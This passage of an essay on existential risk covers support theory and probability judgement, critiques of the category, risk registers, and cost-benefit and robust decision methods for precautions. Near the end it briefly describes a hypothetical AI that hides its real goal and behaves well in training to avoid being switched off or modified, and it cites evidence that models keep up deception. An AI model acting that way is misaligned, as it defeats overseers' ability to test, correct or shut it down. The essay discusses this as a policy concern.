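A follow-up experiment is more relevant to estimating total risk. People who saw a shorter diagram also gave a lower overall probability that the car wouldn't start, because they forgot some of the possible causes.

Doctors make similar errors. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half of them estimated the probabilities of two diagnoses and of "none of the above", which they gave an average of 50%. The others also estimated the probabilities of three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. Those three diagnoses and the second group's "none of the above" covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above", but their probabilities added up to 69%. The probability of gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, fell from 31%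 to 16%.

In a second experiment, 52 physicians read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each of them estimated the probability of only one of four outcomes, and the averages were as follows:

- dying in hospital, 14%;
- leaving hospital but dying within a year, 26%;
- living between one and ten years, 55%;
- living more than ten years, 69%.

Exactly one of these must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%. They add up to 164%.

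### Why the parts add up to more than the whole

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). In their account, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description *A* has some support, *s*(*A*), which is how strong the evidence for it seems. As Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, set out the theory, the judged probability of *A* as against *B* is

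*s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)).

People tend to see a description as better supported when its parts are listed, because the list reminds them of possibilities they had overlooked or makes the possibilities more vivid.

Suppose there are five suspects in a murder, exactly one is guilty, and the evidence against each has a support of 1. Someone judging the first suspect should compare 1 with the others' total of 4 and answer 20%. If she thinks of the other four only as "somebody else", their combined support might seem to be 2.4, and she would answer 1/3.4, or 29%. If other people judge the other suspects in the same way, the five probabilities add up to 147%. Brenner and Koehler describe an experiment with five suspects in which the total was further above 100% when people had more incriminating information about all of them.

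The effect largely disappears when there are only two possibilities. Redelmeier and colleagues asked some medical students for the probability that the heart attack patient would survive his stay in hospital and asked others for the probability that he would die. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. The effect therefore arises because people neglect possibilities that nobody has mentioned, not because they exaggerate whatever they are asked about.

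A long list of possible disasters can raise the total probability that people give to existential risk, but the theory implies that a detailed list of the ways humanity might survive would lower it. Readers are likely to give a higher estimate if an author describes ten routes to extinction and sums up everything else as "or we survive" than if she describes ten ways in which governments, engineers or luck might prevent a disaster. Dividing a danger into steps that must all happen, as Carlsmith did, also tends to lower estimates. The experiments therefore show only that published estimates may depend on how the question was laid out, not that they are too high. The surveyed AI researchers may be another example, since they gave a higher median when the question named a cause.

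Listing causes can also correct a mistake, since reminding doctors of appendicitis when they have forgotten it should improve their judgement. But all four groups of physicians in the heart attack experiment overestimated the frequencies reported in medical journals, so drawing attention to a possibility can also lead people to exaggerate its likelihood. Researchers can check estimates about heart attacks against those frequencies, but they have no such frequencies for extinction, so they can't tell whether listing its causes has improved an estimate or inflated it.

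One can check whether estimates of separate risks add up to more than the estimate for all risks combined. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median estimates of extinction from AI, nuclear war, engineered pathogens and natural causes add up to about 0.46%, well below their median of 1% for all causes. Perhaps the sum doesn't exceed the total because most of these questions were asked together and participants had months to compare them. This is only a rough check, because medians need not add up exactly and some risk could come from other causes.

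The way possibilities are described can affect what people do as well as what they believe. Redelmeier and colleagues told 148 medical students about a woman with a fever and a headache. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a brain scan. When it also named several more serious conditions, 32% did. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities described at a similar level of detail. By that advice, someone comparing AI with pandemics should not set a dozen AI scenarios against the single word "pandemic".

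### Values in the definition

Some critics think the category also depends on an unusual view of what would make the future good. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) describe the approach that has dominated the field as "techno-utopian", combining utilitarianism and longtermism with transhumanism, which favours using technology to change human nature and abilities. On this view, an existential catastrophe is the loss of an enormous amount of future value, and extinction is only one cause. In a later version of the paper, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that most people do not share these values, so it is undemocratic for a field that claims to speak for humanity to rely on them.

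People who agree about all of a policy's effects could still disagree about whether it is a safety measure, because they define "existential catastrophe" differently. Suppose governments permanently ban any AI more capable than people. If an existential catastrophe means extinction, the ban removes one possible cause. If it means losing most of humanity's potential, and that potential depends on very advanced AI, the ban could itself be an existential catastrophe.

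Cremer and Kemp also object to the influence of a few rich donors. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy had given over $14 million to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom and Ord worked. It had also given $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, over $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risks, and $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, not all of it about existential risk. Dependence on a few funders can make researchers reluctant to criticise the funders' assumptions, but it does not show that the assumptions are wrong. Researchers with other funders would still need to examine the evidence about each danger.

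Some readers who discussed the paper online pointed out that people need not be transhumanists or utilitarians to want to prevent extinction. They need only believe that the future could contain much more of value than the present and that people have a duty to protect it. Others thought that disagreements about what will happen explain more of the variation in estimates than definitions do. Another reply was that different moral communities can specialise in different problems, and that longtermists have little influence over most of the world's spending. That is a reasonable defence of how private donors spend their own money, but it is less convincing when the same people advise governments on decisions that affect everyone.

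One reader found the focus on space settlement and total utilitarianism excessive, given the variety of views in the field. Beard and Torres's history of the field, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, also distinguishes three "waves" of research and describes only the first as explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian. Criticism of the first wave may therefore apply less well to later work.

Replacing "existential catastrophe" with "extinction" would not be quite enough. Greaves points out that humanity will inevitably die out someday, so people cannot be trying to prevent extinction as such. Forecasters can avoid this difficulty by adding a date, as the tournament did. They then don't need to judge the value of the distant future, but they leave out outcomes that many people would consider almost as bad, such as a permanent global tyranny.

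Cremer and Kemp propose separating the analysis of human extinction and global catastrophe from ethical questions about extinction and the best kind of society. Researchers could separately estimate the chances of extinction, collapse and lasting tyranny, and leave readers to decide how bad each would be. Beard and colleagues similarly note that people use "existential catastrophe" both to describe an event and to judge it. Separate estimates would make the disagreements easier to find, though choosing which outcomes to study would still involve value judgements.

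### Hazards, vulnerability and exposure

Cremer and Kemp also want the field to learn from recent work on risk assessment. Researchers who study floods and earthquakes commonly distinguish the hazard (the event itself) from exposure (who and what is in its path) and vulnerability (how easily it harms them). An earthquake is a hazard, a town on the fault line is exposed to it, and the town is also vulnerable if its houses are built of unreinforced brick.

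Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas applied this distinction to existential risk in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018). They argue that researchers have focused too much on spectacular hazards and so have considered too few policies. They think a catastrophe could also come from ordinary weaknesses in technology, law and society, many of which would not seem like global risks when considered separately.

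Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related argument about AI in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one. In the second, AI causes many smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecure computer systems and the loss of trust in institutions. These interact and gradually weaken society, until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

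These approaches lead to different responses to the same event. One example is a pandemic in which so many farm workers, drivers and port staff fall ill or stay at home that cities begin to run out of food.

| Approach | What it examines | Actions it brings into view |
|---|---|---|
| Single hazard | The virus | Safer laboratories, early detection, faster vaccines |
| Vulnerability | Why the food supply fails | Food reserves, protective equipment for essential workers, trained replacements |
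| Exposure | Who depends on the failing supply | More than one supplier or port, more local production, shifts that keep workers apart |
| Accumulation | What weakened society beforehand | Manual alternatives to automated ordering, secure software, action against medical disinformation |

Several of these actions don't require estimating how likely the virus is to kill everyone. A city official can find out how many days of food the city has, or whether one software company handles most of its orders. She can also run an exercise to test a remedy, but nobody can test a remedy for human extinction that way.

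Reducing a vulnerability can also help against several hazards at once. Suppose a pandemic has a 10% chance of disrupting the world's food supply this century, a nuclear war 5% and a volcanic eruption 1%, and that each disruption would have a 2% chance of leading to civilisation collapsing. Ignoring overlaps, the total risk of collapse by these routes is 0.32%. Halving the chance of a disruptive pandemic would reduce that risk by 0.1 percentage points, while halving the chance that a disruption leads to collapse would reduce it by 0.16, even if nobody knew which of the three disasters to expect.

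Food reserves would not protect anyone from a virus that killed everyone it infected or from a hostile AI that could find and seize the reserves. In such cases, preventing the hazard may be the only remedy. Almost anything can also count as a vulnerability, including debt, loneliness and bad roads, so officials trying to reduce vulnerabilities still have to choose where to begin. To do that, they need at least a rough idea of what is likely to go wrong and how much each weakness matters.

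The accumulative account also needs evidence that harms accumulate, since societies often repair damage and sometimes learn from it. If a society starts with 100 points of capacity to cope and each disruption takes away five, it will be no weaker after a hundred disruptions as long as it regains all five points each time. If it regains only four, it will have lost half its capacity after fifty disruptions. Kasirzadeh describes how losses could build up in this way, but showing that they are doing so would require measuring both damage and recovery. At least some of this measurement could be done within years, for example by recording how long hospitals take to restore their systems after cyberattacks.

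If she is right, the division between present harms and existential risk is partly artificial. Work on disinformation or insecure software would also be work on existential risk, and people debating which of the two deserves attention would sometimes be debating the same project.

### What a national risk register can list

Governments group dangers in their own ways, which also affects what officials prepare for. The United Kingdom publishes a National Risk Register to help people plan for emergencies. In the 2023 edition, officials assess the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years, and of deliberate attacks over two. They then place each risk in one of five likelihood bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%.

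A short window makes long-term dangers look small. If the tournament experts' 3% risk of extinction from AI by 2100 were spread evenly over the 78 years, the chance in any five would be

1 − 0.97^(5/78),

or about 0.195%, which is just inside the lowest band. Over the whole period, the same danger would fall in the middle band, from 1% to 5%. The superforecasters' 0.38% comes to about 0.02% over five years, also in the lowest band. So does the impact of an asteroid more than 140 metres across, which has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of happening somewhere on Earth in five years. The register would put all three in the same place, although one estimate rests on astronomical surveys and the other two on disputed judgement. An even spread is also a doubtful assumption for AI, as it was for Ord's 10%.

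The impact scores have the opposite problem. The top band for deaths begins at just over 1,000, so a heatwave that killed 2,000 people and a pandemic that killed everyone in the country would get the same score for deaths. The scores also reflect other kinds of harm, but they cannot show that the pandemic would be tens of thousands of times deadlier.

Officials also assess a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, leaving out versions they consider too unlikely to plan for. Pandemics can therefore rank near the top of the register even though it omits the most extreme ones. The register separately covers "chronic" risks, which do continuous damage instead of causing a single emergency, and the 2023 edition discusses AI partly under this heading. A danger that builds slowly and ends in an emergency does not fit neatly into either category.

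The register's five-year window suits a hospital manager who needs to plan for flooding and power cuts over the next few winters. But the absence of extinction from the register does not mean that officials examined it and found it negligible. A second list with a window of fifty or a hundred years and a higher top band would let officials compare such dangers, but they would have to publish estimates for which they have little evidence.

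### Whether existential risk distracts from present harms

A common political objection to the category is that warnings about extinction distract people from harms that AI is already causing. An essay published by Flux asks why the people who build and profit from AI are leading the call to focus on existential risk, and suggests that drawing attention to a hypothetical threat requires far less sacrifice from them than dealing with immediate harms and costs.

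Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in all, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, then said how concerned they were about various risks. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Whichever headlines they had read, people were more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

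This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people forget everything else. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems. But the experiments tested only one way in which distraction could happen, so the blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* overstates the case when it says that the claim of distraction "simply is not true".

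Participants answered soon after reading a few headlines, so the results do not show what happens after years of news coverage, or when editors replace stories about biased software with stories about superintelligence. More importantly, people can rate every risk as very worrying, because the ratings do not have to add up to a fixed total. In the car experiment, people had to divide 100 failures among the causes, so giving more to the battery meant giving less to something else. Money and working time, unlike concern, also have to be divided from a fixed total.

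Concern also may not lead to action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications organisations, argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation. Their psychological explanations include people's reluctance to think about death and difficulty imagining exponential growth. They find that concern rises more readily when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. This fits the finding that people worry more about immediate harms, but it also suggests that a campaign about extinction might achieve little even if it doesn't distract people from those harms.

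Neither study examines budgets or institutions. Suppose a regulator has 20 staff who investigate discrimination and fraud involving AI. If the government moves five of them to study loss of control, present harms get less attention, even if the public remains worried about them. Alarm about extinction might instead persuade the government to pay for ten more staff, and some of their work on testing AI systems would also help the original investigators. A survey of the public cannot distinguish these cases. Distinguishing them would require comparing what agencies, research funders and parliaments spent their money and time on before and after they took up existential risk, and estimating what they would have done otherwise.

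## Acting now when the probability is unknown

A regulator has to assign its staff to something, even if no one can give it a reliable probability of catastrophe. But it usually needs to know only whether the danger is large enough to justify a precaution, and some precautions are worth taking even if the danger turns out to be negligible.

### Break-even probabilities

The break-even probability is the probability of a catastrophe above which a given precaution is worth its cost. Consider a programme that costs $1 billion a year and cuts by 1% (a hundredth of its value) the annual chance of a disaster that would kill 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States. If the government values each life at $10 million, the disaster would cost $3.4 quadrillion. When its annual chance is *p*, the programme is worth

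0.01 × *p* × $3.4 quadrillion = *p* × $34 trillion

a year. This equals the $1 billion cost when *p* is about 1 in 34,000, so the programme pays if the danger is greater than that.

If the programme cuts the chance by only 0.01%, the break-even figure rises to about 1 in 340. The 2022 tournament's median estimates of extinction from AI by 2100, spread evenly over the years, come to about 1 in 2,600 a year for the experts and 1 in 20,000 for the superforecasters.

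| Share of the danger removed | Break-even annual chance | Worth it on the experts' estimate | Worth it on the superforecasters' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 34,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.1% | 1 in 3,400 | Yes | No |
| 0.01% | 1 in 340 | No | No |

The two groups' disagreement about the probability matters only in the middle row. In the other rows, the answer depends on how well the programme works, which may be just as hard to estimate. Someone who thinks 1% and 0.01% are equally likely to be correct can use their average, about 0.5%, which gives a break-even chance of 1 in 17,000.

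Many precautions also have other benefits. If *C* is the yearly cost, *B* the value of the other benefits, *e* the share of the danger removed and *L* the loss from the disaster, the break-even probability is

(*C* − *B*) / (*e* × *L*).

If the programme also prevented $900 million of ordinary illness a year, only $100 million of its cost would still need justifying. If it were 1% effective, it would then be worth funding whenever the annual chance of the disaster was above 1 in 340,000. If the other benefits covered the whole cost, the programme would be justified without an estimate of the probability, provided it did not make the disaster more likely.

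That condition can be hard to check. If nobody knows whether a cut in nuclear arsenals would make war more or less likely, *e* could be positive or negative. A better estimate of the chance of war would show how much was at stake but not whether to make the cut.

### A case that counts only present people

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter in *Essays on longtermism* (2025), Shulman and Thornley apply cost-benefit analysis to a large package of precautions for the United States. They argue that the case for preventing catastrophes does not depend on longtermism.

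In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley count only disasters that kill at least 5 billion people. They combine Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war to get a 17% chance of such a disaster over the next century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. They propose a package of prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, wastewater monitoring for new diseases, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

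With a world population below 9 billion, each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in the catastrophe. The package would therefore save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive in 2025, so counting only them leaves $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost.

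They chose most of these figures to be unfavourable to their case. They think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million for each life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit to all Americans is over $8 trillion, about 20 times the cost. They also leave out the benefits to other countries and the value of preventing smaller disasters.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, makes a similar argument about AI alone. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than yearly economic output per American, which Stanford GSB (2026) puts at $86,000. If the danger is spread over two decades, Jones calculates that spending 5% of national output a year could be justified if it removed the whole risk. If it removed only a tenth of the risk, the most worth spending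 would be about 0.5%. In most versions of his fuller model, spending at least 1% a year is worthwhile even if future generations are given no value.

Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the COVID-19 pandemic to address a roughly 0.3% risk of death. This shows that people will accept large economic losses to avoid a danger, but they could see COVID-19 spreading. It is much less clear that they would give up as much to avoid a danger whose existence is disputed.

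### How far the result depends on the inputs

The most doubtful input in Shulman and Thornley's calculation is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. They defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds that fit our evidence about the present one, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Imagining these worlds makes the claim easier to picture but gives no evidence for it.

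The figure also depends more on the disputed probabilities than it appears to. A reduction of 0.1 points is about an eighteenth of Shulman and Thornley's 1.85% estimate. If the package would remove an eighteenth of the danger, whatever its size, the danger must be at least 1.4% a decade for the benefit to present Americans to cover the cost. Someone who thinks the danger is a tenth of their estimate would therefore reject the package. On their more favourable assumptions, a danger of about 0.09% a decade would be enough, but only if the package removed more than a quarter of it.

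A package can also pass the test even if much of its spending would fail on its own. Suppose the best $100 billion of spending achieves 0.07 of the 0.1 points, and the other $300 billion achieves 0.03. On the cautious assumptions, the first part is worth $452 billion and the second only $194 billion, so the government should fund only the first.

Precautions can also make one another less useful. Shulman and Thornley give a hypothetical example in which an engineered virus has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people this decade and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first probability, and wastewater monitoring would halve the second. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but adding the second measure removes only another 0.25. They use this example to argue that spending beyond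 what cost-benefit analysis supports would reduce existential risk by comparatively little. The example is also a reason to test each part of their own package assuming the other parts are already in place.

The result may not hold in smaller or poorer countries. A country with a fifth of the population that valued each life at a fifth as much would gain about $26 billion for the same $400 billion. Countries could share the cost, as Shulman and Thornley suggest, but they would first have to agree on who pays.

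The value of a life is also open to dispute. Governments estimate it by scaling up what people pay to avoid small risks, often around 1 in 10,000. This works badly for large risks, because few people could pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death. The method is more reasonable for Shulman and Thornley's package, which would cost each American about $1,200 and lower the risk of death by about 1 in 1,800. But some American health analysts use a threshold of $50,000 for each year of healthy life. By that standard the package would be worth only about $206 billion, though Shulman and Thornley consider the threshold outdated and think many of the individual measures would still be worth their cost.

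### Avoiding the worst outcome

Cost-benefit analysis needs at least a rough probability, so some people prefer rules that don't require one. To compare these rules, we can use an invented example in which a government has to decide what to do about a new technology. Each result has a score for how good it would be, with 0 for a catastrophe.

| Decision | The technology is safe | It is dangerous and gives early signs | It is dangerous and gives no early signs |
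|---|---|---|---|
| Allow it | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Allow and monitor it | 95 | 80 | 0 |
| Ban it | 40 | 40 | 40 |

One rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here that means a ban, because only a ban rules out catastrophe. The rule gives this answer whether the third column has an even chance of being true or one in a trillion, so anyone who can imagine a disaster can use it to justify a ban. The rule also gives no answer if people might need the technology to survive some other danger, because then a ban could end in catastrophe too, and all three options would have the same worst outcome.

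A more moderate version takes a range of probabilities, evaluates each option at the most pessimistic probability for that option, and selects the one with the highest expected value. In the earlier choice between a precaution and a health programme that would certainly save 1,000 people, the most pessimistic probability of catastrophe is 10%. At that probability the precaution saves more lives in expectation, so the rule selects it. If the top of the range were 0.1%, the precaution would save only 800 in expectation, and the rule would select the health programme. The top of the range therefore determines the choice, even though it is often the figure with the least evidence. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) object that such rules give the most extreme probabilities too much influence and ignore how well a policy does at more moderate ones.

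### Taking precautions under uncertainty

Under a modest version of the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty about a serious danger is not a reason to delay measures against it. This is a good answer to someone who wants proof that a technology could kill everyone before agreeing to monitor it, but it does not help the government in the example choose between monitoring and a ban.

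A stricter version of the precautionary principle forbids any action that might cause a catastrophe, but precautions can be dangerous too. If allowing a technology might lead to disaster and banning it might leave people defenceless against a different disaster, the strict version forbids both. People could avoid this by considering only dangers that are plausible enough, but that requires a rough judgement of probability. The modest version requires one too, because a government that accepts that it may act without certainty still has to decide whether a measure's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

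### Doing acceptably well in many scenarios

A third approach comes from researchers who plan for floods, energy and climate change. When a single probability seems unjustified, they look for a policy that gives acceptable results across a wide range of possible futures. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) call this "robust satisficing", which means deciding what result would be good enough and then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances.

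Mogensen and Thorstad describe how David Robalino and Robert Lempert used such methods in 2000 to compare a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of both. Robalino and Lempert built a computer model of how people choose their energy and used evidence to limit its uncertain quantities to plausible ranges. They selected 1,611 combinations of values to represent the possible futures. In each future, they measured a policy's "regret", or how far it fell short of the best policy for that future. Finally, they searched for futures in which a promising policy would do badly.

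They found that the combination could do better than the tax alone if people's preferences varied and either the technology had large returns to scale or people learned about it by using it. They also compared the policies at different probabilities of severe climate damage and of these economic conditions, and found the combination preferable when both probabilities were moderate or high. A government could use this result without agreeing on either probability, much as it could use a break-even probability.

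Such an analysis can also suggest options that nobody had considered. In a flood-protection example from BSPS's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, planners might find a new arrangement of walls after seeing where the existing proposals fail. This may be the method's main practical advantage, because it does not depend on accepting any particular rule for the final choice.

The rule depends heavily on what counts as acceptable. In the example of the new technology, if a result of at least 50 is acceptable, monitoring succeeds in two of the three scenarios, allowing the technology without monitoring succeeds in one, and a ban succeeds in none. If a result of at least 30 is acceptable, a ban succeeds in all three. Two officials who agree about every consequence could therefore make different choices because they disagree about what is acceptable.

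Planners often define an acceptable result as one with little regret, meaning that no available option would have done much better. Mogensen and Thorstad argue that this definition is unsuitable for catastrophes. If a ban were politically impossible, monitoring would have no regret in the third scenario, even though everyone might die. They therefore recommend a fixed threshold that does not depend on which options are available.

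They also use an analogy with voting to explain, in part, why one should count the scenarios in which a policy is acceptable instead of those in which it is best. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a combined tax and subsidy and 40% prefer a tax alone. If the ballot lists two versions of the combination, each may get 30%, and the tax wins. If people can vote for every policy they find acceptable, supporters of one version will usually vote for the other too, so the vote will not split. Similarly, a policy should not look worse because it has been divided into several variants.

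A harder problem is that the result depends on how analysts divide the scenarios. If they split the one scenario without early signs into ten slightly different ones, monitoring would be acceptable in two scenarios out of twelve instead of two out of three. In a closer comparison, this could reverse the decision even though nothing about the technology had changed. Counting scenarios treats them as equally likely, which reintroduces the probabilities the method was meant to avoid. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a reply for cases where analysts count probability distributions, since no single distribution need be correct. They concede that it does not work for scenarios, because exactly one of those will turn out to be true.

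As Mogensen and Thorstad point out, the methods are also too recent for anyone to have observed their long-run results.

### Policies that help even if the risk is negligible

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor give governments similar advice. They reject the published estimates and recommend policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. They also want governments to respond better to new evidence. They see a role for forecasts of AI's test scores or economic effects, which people can check.

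A policy that is worthwhile even at negligible risk has a break-even probability of zero. This is a sensible test for finding policies that people with very different estimates can support, but it is too strict to require of every policy. It would rule out the $1 billion programme with no other benefits, even though that programme is worth its cost at any annual risk above 1 in 34,000.

A policy should also do well if the risk is high. Helping companies develop AI faster might be useful if the danger is negligible but disastrous if it is not. Governments can compare a policy with doing nothing at the lowest and highest probabilities in the range. If the policy is better at both, it is better at every probability in between, because expected value changes linearly with the probability when the other inputs stay fixed.

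Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, but they left their argument for this to a later essay. Without that argument, the claim is open to the objection that if nobody can estimate the danger from AI, it is hard to see how anyone could be confident that a restriction would increase it.

Their demand that governments justify any estimate they use to restrict people's freedom is more convincing, because it does not depend on that claim. A ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download, for example, would hurt the companies and users who benefit from such models. This is a good reason to demand more evidence for a ban than for a research grant. But it does not show that the ban would do more harm than good, and if the danger gives no early signs, the evidence may arrive too late.

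### Surveys and surveillance

Some precautions, such as asteroid surveys, produce results that people can check and also improve the estimate of the danger. Astronomers can measure their progress by how many asteroids they find. By tracking most of the large ones, they have already cut the estimated chance of a major impact this century to about a twentieth of the long-run rate. A survey saves lives only if it finds an asteroid on course for the Earth early enough for people to deflect it or evacuate the area. If it finds none, which is much more likely, governments can spend less on deflection.

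Disease surveillance has more immediate benefits. Shulman and Thornley discuss a proposed Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would look for unusual changes in the genetic material in waterways and wastewater. Because it would not search only for known diseases, it might detect an engineered virus. A system covering the United States would cost an estimated $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run, averaging about $12.2 billion a year over a decade.

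Spending on pandemic prevention can be justified without appealing to the risk of extinction. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. On that estimate, lowering the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than they expect all their proposed pandemic measures to cost. They put the observed frequency of such pandemics at about one a century, or 1% a year, so the measures would have to prevent a fifth of them to achieve that reduction.

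By the same reasoning, the observatory alone would pay for itself if it lowered the annual chance by about 0.08 percentage points, which means preventing one such pandemic in thirteen. If these pandemics happen only once every 300 years, it would have to prevent nearly one in four. Detection alone does not stop an outbreak, so the benefit also depends on how quickly officials respond. They could test the system on ordinary outbreaks by checking whether it detects them before hospitals do and how often it raises false alarms.

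Surveillance would improve estimates of common diseases faster than estimates of engineered ones. Ten years without an engineered outbreak would still be compatible with an annual chance of up to about 26%, by the same 95% bound used for nuclear war. But detecting several small releases would be strong evidence that the danger was real.

Tests of AI systems can find faults that matter to present users and also provide evidence about larger dangers. Lohn mentions evidence that models maintain deceptive behaviour 85% of the time, but experts do not know when a model would begin to deceive people or how society would respond.

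### Dangers that give no early warning

Actions whose results can be checked within a few years work best against dangers with early signs. A virus that spread for weeks before causing symptoms could infect a large part of the population before doctors noticed it. Wastewater monitoring might still detect it, but only if enough of its genetic material was present in the wastewater being tested.

AI could be a harder problem. Shulman and Thornley describe a system that learns people will switch it off or modify it if they discover its real goal. It would then have reason to behave well in training until AI systems were powerful enough to defeat any human response. If that happened, years of good test results would be poor evidence of safety, because a safe system and a dangerous one would both produce them. Better ways to examine how systems work internally might distinguish the two, which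 is one reason Shulman and Thornley want governments to fund such research.

Present-focused policies may also neglect preparations for after a disaster. A refuge whose occupants could rebuild civilisation would save few of the people now alive, so it would probably fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley think a government should still build one if its citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. If Americans gave an average of $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion annually. Shulman and Thornley do not want governments to go far beyond what citizens are willing to pay, because they think heavy costs for tiny reductions in risk would be democratically unacceptable.

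A government may be unable to avoid judging the probability of a danger that has no early signs. In the example of the new technology, suppose the government knows that the technology is either safe or dangerous without early signs. Monitoring is worth 95 if the technology is safe, while a ban is worth 40 in either case. If a catastrophe counts as 0, the ban is better only when the chance of danger exceeds 58%, but if it counts as −1,000, the ban is better above about 5%. Monitoring cannot show whether the chance of danger exceeds the threshold, so the government has to judge both how likely the catastrophe is and how bad it would be.
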